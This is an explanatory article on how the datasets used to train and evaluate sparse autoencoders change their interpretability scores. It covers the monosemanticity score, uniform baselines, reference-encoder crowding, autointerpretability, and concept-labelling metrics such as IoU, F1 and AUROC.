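# How the choice of dataset changes interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders

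## What is scored and where datasets enter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network, the base model, as a short list of active features. Researchers train SAEs because the raw units of a large network rarely have one clear meaning, and they hope that the features will. To check, they give features interpretability scores, which are meant to measure how well a person could understand what a feature responds to.

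An interpretability score depends on both the images or texts used to train the SAE and those used to judge its features. Changing the data used for judging can raise or lower a feature's score even if the feature stays the same.

### Activations, features and the SAE equations

When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list has 768 entries in BERT, an early language model, and 1,024 in the later Pythia-410M. Each entry is called a neuron. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes neurons that fire for objects as different as cellphones and rulers.

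A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few concepts occur at once. Most data meet that condition. *Position* (2025) points out that a single picture contains very few of the many concepts that a whole image collection may span.

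An SAE tries to recover those directions. Write x for the activations on one input, a vector of d numbers. The encoder computes a code z of n numbers, usually with n larger than d, and the decoder rebuilds x from the code as well as it can:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature is one position in the code z. Its activation on an input is the number at that position, and its direction is the matching column of D, which is the same for every input. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus b. The details vary between papers. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues leave out b and set D to the transpose of E.

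Even the offset b depends on the training data. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers usually set b to the geometric median of the training set, a kind of central point. An SAE trained on animal photographs would then measure every later input relative to a typical animal photograph.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, averaged over the training data:

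‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 term penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 term with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. They did this because L1 only approximates what they want to limit, the number of active features (written L0), and also shrinks every positive activation. TopK also lets the researcher choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

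TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so changing the dataset can change whether a given pattern is encoded. A pattern that ranks among the k strongest on a plain shirt can drop out of the code in a crowded outdoor scene, even though it looks the same, because other features there are stronger.

### Rare features and dead features

Sparsity can also describe a single feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls a feature sparse when the probability that it is present in an input is far below one. This probability depends on the dataset. A feature for stripes is rare in images of landscapes but common in images of zebras, so it can be sparse in one dataset and not in another.

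The extreme case is a dead feature, which never activates. In practice, this can only be checked on a finite sample, so Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of features were dead. With a different initialisation and an extra loss term, the share was 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

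The base model matters as much as the training recipe. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical configurations on two models. Almost no features were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. They explain this using the average activation vector μ. For an activation x, a feature with encoder weights w computes w·μ + w·(x − μ) before ReLU, and only the second term varies with the input. If μ is large and w points away from it, the sum is never positive, so the feature is dead. Subtracting μ from the activations first cut the share of dead features at initialisation on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

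Simon and colleagues also derive Φ(−C/γ) as the share of features that ReLU silences at initialisation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the size of the mean relative to the variation around it, and C grows with the number of inputs examined. For γ = 3, the formula gives about 8% dead features with 100,000 inputs and about 15% with 1,000, because a smaller sample contains fewer inputs extreme enough to activate a feature. Some features that look dead would therefore activate on inputs outside the sample.

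The same thing happens when researchers score a trained SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 candidate features from an SAE on Pythia-160M. Of these, 258 had at least one activating example on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Features with no activating example on Wikipedia have no score there, rather than a bad one.

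### One feature, one SAE, two SAEs

Interpretability scores fall into three families. Scores based on image similarity, such as the monosemanticity score, measure how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Scores based on labelled concepts measure how closely a feature's activations match human labels on the data. Autointerpretability scores measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature activates.

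All of these scores start with a single feature. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, list an autointerpretability score of 0.57 for a feature described as the number 5 (with weaker activity on names), and −0.11 for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object". They then average the scores of 150 features to judge a whole dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses such averages to rank 90 SAEs of five architectures.

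Changing the dataset affects these uses differently. A single feature's score depends on the examples that activate it, which may all be new. An average over features is steadier, which can be misleading. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues on Pythia-160M, the mean of one autointerpretability score, detection, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while the order of the features changed a great deal. That reordering is acceptable for reporting the SAE's average but not for picking out its ten clearest features. The average also shifts when features that don't activate on the new dataset are excluded.

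The choice of dataset often affects two SAEs unequally, which changes the difference between their scores. Chiaburu and colleagues computed mean autointerpretability scores for SAEs on the vision model SigLIP. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, an SAE with the L1 penalty scored 0.352 and one that selects features by matching pursuit (one at a time, each fitted to what the earlier ones left unexplained) scored 0.275. On Caltech 101, a collection of everyday objects, the scores were 0.252 and 0.276, so the ranking flipped. However, the gap on Caltech 101 is small, and each SAE was trained and evaluated on a single collection, so the flip alone doesn't show whether the training data or the evaluation data was responsible.

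### The four entry points for data

A score depends on the data used to pretrain the base model, train the SAE, evaluate the SAE, and build the scorer. Two of the studies above used the following data for these four purposes.

| Entry point | Chiaburu and colleagues (images) | van der Ben and colleagues (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DINOv2, ViT, SigLIP | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B |
| SAE training data | CUB, a 100-class part of ImageNet, Caltech 101 | For Pythia-160M, text distributed like the Pile |
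| Evaluation dataset | The same three collections | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Scorer | LLaVA writes captions; Gemma explains and predicts | Gemini Flash scores; Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini explains |

Suppose a feature of a vision SAE fires on stripes. In a collection of animal photographs, the images that activate it most strongly show zebras, so an observer labels it "zebra". In a shop catalogue, they show shirts and curtains, and the label becomes "fabric".

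Pretraining limits which features an SAE can find. If the base model never learned to tell striped things from plain ones, no SAE can extract a stripes feature from its activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs to compare CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and reports fundamental differences between their features.

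The SAE's training data then limit which of the available directions it learns. If stripes are scarce, a stripe feature may never form. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* illustrates one way this could happen. An SAE can lower its loss by using many features to cover one continuous quantity, possibly at the expense of rarer features. And if every striped thing in the training set is a zebra, the objective doesn't require the SAE to separate the stripes from the mane and the grass.

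The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of activations an SAE sees. Reconstruction and related measures needed substantially less data than large-scale training currently uses, but features recurred more reliably across runs with more data. Even on the same dataset, SAEs with different random seeds or settings often learn different sets of features, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes. For example, a stripes feature in one run may have no exact counterpart in another.

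Once the SAE is trained and frozen, the evaluation dataset determines which of a feature's activations an observer sees. Among the animals, the description "zebra" predicts the invented feature's activations almost perfectly, missing only those on a few tigers, but in the catalogue it predicts none of them. A dataset can just as easily hide that a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still earned a high score. Only a test set with many other uses of "stop" would expose the mistake.

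The scorer also brings in its own data. A monosemanticity score needs a reference encoder, an image model that supplies the similarities. An encoder that learned to group pictures by object will place a zebra far from a striped shirt, so the stripes feature will look incoherent on a mixed collection. A captioner's instructions also matter. Chiaburu and colleagues instructed theirs to describe textures, shapes and colours, which favours "black and white stripes" over "zebra". If a concept list has no entry for stripes, "zebra" may be the best match. Gao and colleagues, who built 61 labelled datasets to test for known concepts, acknowledge that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

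### Why a score changes

Suppose the invented feature scores 0.8 on the animals and 0.5 on the catalogue. The gap has three possible causes, which require different responses.

A difference in scores between datasets may be sampling noise. Scorers look at few examples per feature, and a second draw from the same animal collection might replace some zebras with tigers and striped fish. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated such draws within one text collection. For the autointerpretability score they call simulation, on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. Noise this large can easily be mistaken for an effect of the dataset. On the same model, stable differences between features accounted for 0.15 of the variance in detection scores across collections and 0.18 across draws from a single collection. Most of the apparent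 disagreement between datasets was therefore also present within a single dataset. Repeating the draws within each collection is the easiest way to check for this.

The gap may also come from the scoring formula. Many formulas rescale a feature's activations by the largest value in the collection. If the zebra photographs activate the stripes feature at 4, and no other image activates it more strongly, each photograph counts as 1 after rescaling. If the collection also includes an op-art poster that activates the feature at 10, each photograph counts as only 0.4. A formula that multiplies the values of two images then gives a pair of zebra photographs a weight of 0.16 instead of 1, even though the feature's response to them hasn't changed.

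The mix of active and inactive examples can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues define their score as the fraction of correct predictions, so an empty description that always yields the prediction "inactive" would score 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.95 on one where 5% of the examples are active. Using the same scale and mix for both collections removes this kind of gap.

The remaining difference may be a real difference in the feature's behaviour. The SAE is frozen, so the feature is the same function on both datasets, but one concept may not cover everything it responds to. "Stripes" covers both zebras and shirts, so in that case the label "zebra" was simply too narrow. If the feature also fires strongly on the catalogue's red sale stickers, no sensible label covers everything. The feature is then polysemantic, which the animal collection didn't show because it contained no stickers.

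Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Those from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed a third pattern. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

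The proposed explanation is partly geometric. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction form a coherent cluster. Results for random directions support this. Their top sentences showed a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. Coherent top examples from one dataset are therefore weak evidence that a unit has one meaning. The experiment tested only neurons and random directions, so it did not measure how often SAE features mislead in the same way.

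Pooling the collections can hide the problem rather than solve it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two collections overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one collection. For the stripes feature, it would contain ten zebras or ten shirts, and the observer would again choose a single label. Listing the strongest examples from each collection separately avoids this.

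## Scores based on image similarity

A large SAE has tens of thousands of features, too many to compare by eye the images that activate each one most strongly. The monosemanticity score (MS) automates this comparison by using the reference encoder to measure how similar the images are. The score also depends on how similar the images in the evaluation dataset are to one another and, in one version of the formula, on how many of them show the feature's concept.

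### From activations to a score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compute the score of one feature in five steps:

1. The SAE gives the feature's activation z(n) on every image n in the evaluation dataset.
2. Min-max normalisation rescales these activations to run from 0 to 1: w(n) = (z(n) − min z) / (max z − min z).
3. The reference encoder turns each image into a vector, its embedding. The similarity s(n, m) of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
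4. Each pair of images gets the weight w(n)w(m), which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly.
5. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ w(n) w(m) s(n, m) / Σ w(n) w(m)

For example, suppose two images of zebras each have w = 1 and an image of a landscape has w = 0.1. The zebra images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the landscape. The zebra pair contributes 0.8 with a weight of 1, and the other two pairs contribute 0.01 each with a weight of 0.1. The score is 0.82 / 1.2, or 0.68, whereas the plain average of the three similarities is 0.33.

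Features differ in how specialised they are, so Pach and colleagues weight all the images instead of taking a fixed number of top ones. A cut-off of 100 images might suit a feature for dogs, but the top 100 for a rare breed would be filled out with other animals.

### Agreement with human judgement

To test the score, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set they thought was more monosemantic. The units included both raw neurons and SAE features. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

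The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases, averaged evenly over score differences from 0 to 0.9. Agreement was 100% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9 but only 56.6% for differences below 0.1, which is little better than guessing. A gap of 0.05 between two individual features therefore barely predicts which one a person would find clearer.

All the images came from ImageNet, so the study supports comparisons between features on one collection. It did not test whether a feature that scores 0.5 on ImageNet looks as coherent as one that scores 0.5 on bird photographs. The participants also saw only the images that activated each feature most strongly. Such images can look coherent even when a unit has several meanings, as the BERT experiments showed. Agreement on image similarity also does not carry over to other measures of interpretability. Chiaburu and colleagues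 computed the score on three image collections and found that established SAE metrics did not correlate with one another or with autointerpretability scores.

### Two versions of the formula

The final step differs between versions of the paper. The published version divides by the total weight, as above, but the equation in the April 2025 preprint divides by the number of pairs. For N images, counting each pair in both orders, it reads:

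MS = Σ w(n) w(m) s(n, m) / (N(N − 1))

The scores reported in the preprint are consistent only with dividing by total weight. Some features score 1.00, which under the printed equation would require every image in the collection to activate the feature fully and have the same embedding direction. Anyone who implements that equation gets a different score under the same name, so when a paper reports an MS, its code or the size of its numbers is worth checking as well as its citation.

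The difference matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature is fully active on a fraction p of the N images and inactive on the rest, and the active images have an average pairwise similarity of q. The pN active images form pN(pN − 1) ordered pairs, each with a weight of 1, and all other pairs have a weight of 0. The weighted sum is therefore pN(pN − 1)q.

Dividing by the total weight, pN(pN − 1), leaves q. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

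pN(pN − 1)q / (N(N − 1)) ≈ p²q

when pN is large. With q = 0.7, the two versions give the following scores.

| Share of images that activate the feature | Divided by total weight | Divided by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.00007 |

The second score is 100 times lower, although the active images are just as alike. Since p depends on the collection, scoring a stripes feature on a general collection instead of animal photographs could cause such a drop on its own. Differences in p can also distort the ranking of features. A common feature with p = 0.1 and dissimilar images (q = 0.2) scores 0.002, while a rare one with p = 0.01 and very similar images (q = 0.9) scores 0.00009.

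Dividing by total weight removes this dependence on p but leaves the scores of rare features noisy. If only two images activate a feature, and they do so equally, its score is the similarity of those two images, so a pair of near-duplicate photographs gives a score close to 1. This may partly explain why the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer in the widest SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained, which had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The mean score did not rise in the same way. For one SAE type on the last layer of CLIP, it fell from 0.23 with four times as many features as neurons to 0.13 with 64 times as many. The best score is therefore a poor summary of an SAE, especially on a small collection of images.

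### The uniform level

Now suppose a feature is equally active on every image, so that w(n) = c for all n. Every pair then has the weight c², which cancels when the sum is divided by the total weight:

MS = c² Σ s(n, m) / (c² × number of pairs) = mean similarity of all pairs

This is the uniform level. A feature that carries no information about the images scores at this level, not at zero. The uniform level describes equal weights rather than the output of step 2, because min-max normalisation cannot rescale a constant activation, whose maximum equals its minimum.

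The level depends on the collection. Suppose the images that activate a feature have an average similarity of 0.7. In a collection of animal photographs with a uniform level of 0.6, they are only slightly more alike than any two images. In a mixed collection with a level of 0.1, they stand out clearly. The raw score is 0.7 in both cases, but the adjusted score

(score − level) / (1 − level)

is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 in the first collection and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 in the second. It is 0 for a feature at the uniform level, 1 if all the active images have the same embedding direction, and negative if they are less alike than average.

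Results on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, suggest that real collections differ in this way. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on iNaturalist with features grouped from broad to specific. The three features in the broadest group averaged 0.67 with CLIP as the reference encoder and 0.06 with DINOv2, while raw neurons on ImageNet averaged only 0.48 and 0.01. The scores of such broad features are probably near the uniform level of iNaturalist, whose pictures resemble one another more than ImageNet's do, but confirming this would require calculating the level directly.

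A simple way to estimate the uniform level is to shuffle the embeddings, assigning each image's embedding to another image at random while the feature's activations stay in place. Each weighted pair is then equally likely to receive the similarity of any pair in the collection, so over many shuffles the scores average out to the uniform level, whatever the feature. Scores from single shuffles vary around that level, more widely for features that few images activate, and this spread indicates how high a score could be by chance. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a study of how image classifiers lose concepts when they learn new tasks, used this method and found that the features it examined scored well above the shuffled baseline.

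The uniform level also affects what the common comparison between SAE features and raw neurons means. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the raw neurons of CLIP averaged 0.0135 at every layer that Pach and colleagues examined, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Scores that close together mostly reflect the collection's uniform level, probably because raw neurons are rarely inactive. For example, if a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on parrots, which make up 1% of the images, and 0.5 on everything else, pairs of parrots carry 0.01² / 0.505², or about 0.04%, of the total weight. The neuron would score at the uniform level even though all the images that activate it most strongly show parrots. Part of the advantage of SAE features in this comparison therefore comes from being inactive on most images.

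Comparisons between images and text need the same adjustment. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at layer 15 of its base model, and says such gaps suggest that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder to learn in vision. That conclusion holds only if the uniform levels are similar. If the level were 0.1 for images and 0.8 for text (invented values), vision would have the higher adjusted score, at 0.44 compared with 0.35 for language.

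### How one image can change every weight

Min-max normalisation takes its range from the two most extreme images, so a single new image can change the weights of all the others. How much this changes the score depends on the formula and on which end of the range moves.

The op-art poster cuts the weight of each pair of zebra photographs from 1 to 0.16. If the score is divided by the number of pairs, it falls by about 84% with 100 zebras. If it is divided by total weight, the common factor cancels, and only the poster's own pairs affect the score. When the zebras have a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.1 to the poster, the score then falls from 0.70 to 0.67 with 100 zebras. With only five, it falls to 0.37, because the poster's pairs make up more than half the total weight.

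An extreme value at the bottom of the range distorts the score more. Most SAE features have a minimum of 0 because they don't activate on many images, but raw neurons can take large negative values. Suppose a neuron's activations lie between 0 and 1 on every image except one, where the activation is −9. After rescaling, all the other images have weights between 0.9 and 1, and the score falls to roughly the level that uniform weights would give. This shift doesn't cancel under either formula, because it adds a constant to the activations instead of multiplying them.

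### Crowded reference encoders

Even on a fixed collection of images, the uniform level depends on the reference encoder. If every embedding has length 1, this level, which is the mean similarity of all pairs, is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. It is close to 0 when the encoder spreads embeddings evenly in all directions, because the average embedding is then short. If the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy, the average is long and even unrelated images have similar embeddings.

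In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured its effect on the score. They used Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark with 100 classes, to train SAEs on three base models: DINOv3, which is trained only on images, and CLIP and BLIP2, which are trained on images and text. For each model they trained 18 SAEs, covering two architectures, three sparsity settings and three widths. They also used the three models as reference encoders.

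The mean similarity between embeddings was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Monosemanticity scores followed the same order, and were consistently highest with CLIP as the reference encoder and lowest with DINOv3. This comparison covers only three encoders, which also differ in other ways, but the formula predicts the same order because the mean similarity is the score a feature would get if it activated equally on all images. Filus and Pokuciński also scored each SAE with its own base model as the reference encoder, and CLIP again scored highest. Because the base model and the reference encoder changed together, the higher scores don't show that CLIP's features are clearer.

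Pach and colleagues scored SAEs on the same CLIP layer with two encoders, which allows a cleaner comparison. For one such SAE, the mean score was 0.61 with a smaller CLIP model as the reference encoder and 0.17 with DINOv2. Using the raw neurons' averages of 0.48 and 0.01 in place of the uniform levels gives adjusted scores of 0.25 and 0.16. The adjustment removes most of the gap, but the scores still depend on the encoder.

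Their human study shows the same difference in scale. With CLIP as the encoder, people agreed with the score in 93% of cases when two units differed by 0.2 to 0.3. With DINOv2, the units had to differ by 0.5 to 0.6 for the same level of agreement. The encoders predicted which unit people would prefer about equally well. When pairs were grouped by their DINOv2 difference, people's agreement with the two encoders never differed by more than 6 percentage points. Changing the encoder therefore seems to affect the size of a score more than its usefulness for ranking features, at least on ImageNet.

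Subtracting the uniform level cannot correct how an encoder measures image similarity. If the encoder groups images by object, zebras and striped shirts remain far apart after the adjustment. The problem becomes more serious when researchers optimise the score. *MonoLoss* (2026) uses it as a training objective. An SAE trained this way may learn features that score well with the encoder used in training, so a fair test would need a different encoder as well as new images.

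### A score without a reference encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that uses the SAE's own code to judge similarity, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). It describes each image by the set of features that are active on it, where active means above the feature's average activation on the SAE's training data. To score a feature, it takes pairs of images on which that feature is active, up to 1,000 of them at random, and computes the overlap of their sets:

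overlap = number of features active on both images / number active on at least one

The TMS is the average overlap between the sets of features that different images activate. If one zebra photograph activates {stripes, mane, grass, hooves} and another activates {stripes, mane, sky}, they share two of five features, an overlap of 0.4. The reasoning is that a feature with one meaning tends to appear alongside similar features, as wings appear with beaks and feathers.

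This assumption can also lower the score of a clear feature. A striped shirt that activates {stripes, collar, buttons} and the first zebra have six distinct features between them and share one, so the overlap is 0.17. The stripes feature therefore scores lower on a collection of zebras and shirts than on zebras alone, even if it responds only to stripes. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural images, where concepts often occur together in a regular way.

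On DINOv3, where crowding is slight, the TMS and the MS ranked features similarly, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs. On CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Inspecting individual features gave some support to the TMS. For example, one DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3 but a TMS of 0.05.

To test whether either score predicts how features behave, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each SAE's code, switched off the features it relied on most for a given class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. They then correlated the fall with each SAE's mean score. On CLIP, with four features removed, the correlation was 0.86 for the TMS and 0.65 for the MS, although neither was significant with 16 removed. The MS had the stronger correlation on DINOv3 however many features they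 removed, and on BLIP2 with up to eight removed. The TMS therefore helps most where the reference encoder is crowded. Each correlation uses 18 SAEs with different sparsity settings. Sparser SAEs tended to have both higher scores and larger falls in accuracy, so sparsity could account for part of the relationship.

Without a reference encoder, the score still depends on data, because the activity thresholds come from the SAE's training images and the pairs come from the evaluation dataset. A feature active on every image has a TMS equal to the average overlap of all pairs, and this uniform level is likely to be higher among bird photographs than in a mixed collection. For one SAE, the mean TMS stayed at 0.084 whether the calculation used at most 50 or 5,000 pairs per feature, but those pairs all came from the same images. Filus and Pokuciński tested only Mini-ImageNet, so the score's stability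 across collections is unknown.

### Choices when computing the score

A report should give both the score and the uniform level, computed from the same images with the same reference encoder. Readers can then calculate the adjusted score and see when a raw score of 0.6 is barely better than chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) also reports a baseline with every score for its satellite data, using an SAE with a frozen random decoder. Dividing by total weight is the better default, because dividing by the number of pairs mixes coherence with frequency.

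The reference encoder should stay the same across all the collections and SAEs being compared. Reports should give its exact version, because "CLIP" covers many models with different embeddings. It should preferably not be the base model, since changing the base model would then also change the standard of similarity. Repeating the calculation with a second encoder whose embeddings are less crowded shows whether a ranking depends on the first.

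Each feature's score on a dataset should appear beside the number of images in that dataset that activate the feature. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 means little if 2,000 images activated the feature in the first dataset and only four did in the second. Setting a minimum count before looking at the scores keeps such cases out of the averages. Because this minimum excludes different features on different datasets, a comparison of mean scores should use only the features that meet it on every dataset and should state how many did not.

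## Scores based on labelled concepts

Scores based on labelled concepts identify what the images that activate a feature have in common, while an image-similarity score can show only that the images are alike. Researchers record the feature's activations on a probe dataset, an evaluation dataset in which people have marked the concepts in each image, and look for the concept that best fits those activations. This gives the feature a name, such as "horse", and a number for how well the name fits. Both depend on which concepts are labelled in the dataset and how often each one appears.

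### Matching a feature to a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a matching procedure that many later studies adapt. They merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. Most of its labels mark individual pixels. The procedure labels a neuron in four steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image.
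2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, and count the neuron as active wherever it passes that threshold.
3. For each concept, measure the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present, and divide it by the area where at least one of the two holds. This ratio, computed over the whole dataset, is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the neuron's label, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

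*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the IoU cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. At that value, the neuron's active area and the concept share only 4% of the area they cover together. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs change how many neurons receive a label but not how the networks rank. This finding supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

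The threshold in step 2 depends on the probe dataset. Suppose a neuron responds to horses. If horses fill 2% of the total image area, the top 0.5% of activations can all fall on horses. If they fill only 0.1%, at least four fifths of the top activations must fall on something else. The fixed share also limits the scores of large concepts. When a concept covers 12.5% of the total image area, a neuron active on 0.5% of that total can reach an IoU of at most 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04, even if it fires only on that concept.

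SAE features allow a simpler rule for deciding when a feature is active, because most of their activations are exactly zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts a feature as active when its activation is above zero. This threshold stays the same on every dataset, but it treats weak and strong activations the same.

Three other measures are common when labels apply to whole images:

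- **F1** is twice the number of images where the feature is active and the concept is present, divided by the number of active images plus the number of images with the concept. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks matches exactly as IoU does.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random image without it, with ties counting as half.
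- **Average precision** uses the precision, which is the share of active images that show the concept, and averages it over all activation thresholds.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested such measures by damaging correct labels. In one test, they removed half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether the score fell. F1 and IoU fell for about 94% of the neurons and average precision for 99%, but AUROC (listed as "inverse AUC" in their results) fell for only 53%. They attribute most such failures to rare concepts.

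Suppose the stripes feature from earlier is equally active on 100 striped images in a collection of 10,000, and 50 of these show zebras and 50 show shirts. For the label "zebra", the AUROC is 0.997, because only 50 of the 9,950 images without zebras activate the feature. The average precision is 0.5, because half of the images that activate the feature show no zebra. The correct label, "stripes", scores 1 on both measures, so AUROC barely separates the two labels.

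Keeping the best match also inflates the score, because the highest of a thousand scores is partly due to luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise choosing a label using one set of images and scoring it on another.

Random directions do much worse on labelled concepts than they did in the BERT experiments, where their top examples looked as coherent as those of neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

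### How a concept's frequency changes the score

Suppose a feature for dogs is active on 80% of images that show a dog (its hit rate) and 2% of images that don't (its false-alarm rate). The table gives its scores on two collections of 10,000 images.

| | Dogs in 12% of images | Dogs in 0.5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with dogs | 1,200 | 50 |
| Hits | 960 | 40 |
| Misses | 240 | 10 |
| False alarms | 176 | 199 |
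| Precision | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| AUROC (feature on or off) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The feature behaves identically in both collections, but its F1 falls by two thirds. With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a concept frequency π, the precision is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

so false alarms swamp the hits when π is small. As *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains, the curve behind AUROC doesn't depend on π. That makes AUROC stable across datasets, but in the second collection it also conceals that false alarms outnumber hits five to one.

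A better remedy is to calculate F1 as if the concept had the same frequency everywhere. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes this for classifiers in general, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula in a study of SAEs. For a reference frequency π₀, it simplifies to:

calibrated F1 = 2h / (1 + h + f(1 − π₀) / π₀)

With π₀ = 5%, the dog feature scores 0.73 on both collections. Any difference that remains after this correction comes from the hit and false-alarm rates. These rates can differ because the collections contain different images. A dog feature, for example, will probably fire by mistake more often on wolves than on kitchens. The rates can also differ by chance, because with only 50 dog images the hit rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

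A concept's frequency also affects how well a useless feature scores. A feature that is active on every image has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the fraction of images that contain the concept. This F1 is 0.21 when the concept appears in 12% of images and 0.01 when it appears in 0.5%. A feature with no clear meaning therefore tends to be labelled with a common concept.

### One model, two probe datasets

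Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how far labels depend on the probe dataset. They studied ordinary neurons, not SAE features, in a ResNet18 image network trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the neurons once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets come from Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

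In the paper, 123 neurons matched a concept with an IoU above 0.04 on both ADE20k and Pascal. Of these, 69 (56%) received very different labels on the two datasets, not counting near-synonyms such as "plant" and "potted plant". Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" on Pascal (IoU 0.171). The figure of 69 comes from the paper's supplement, which lists each neuron, so it is better supported than the 60 given in the main text.

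If a polysemantic neuron responds to both pool tables and horses, both labels could be correct. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each neuron's two labels on both datasets. Both labels scored above 0.04 on the same dataset for only 7 of the 69 neurons. For neuron 239, "horse" scored 0.011 on ADE20k and "pool table" scored 0 on Pascal. They concluded that polysemanticity does not explain why the labels changed between datasets.

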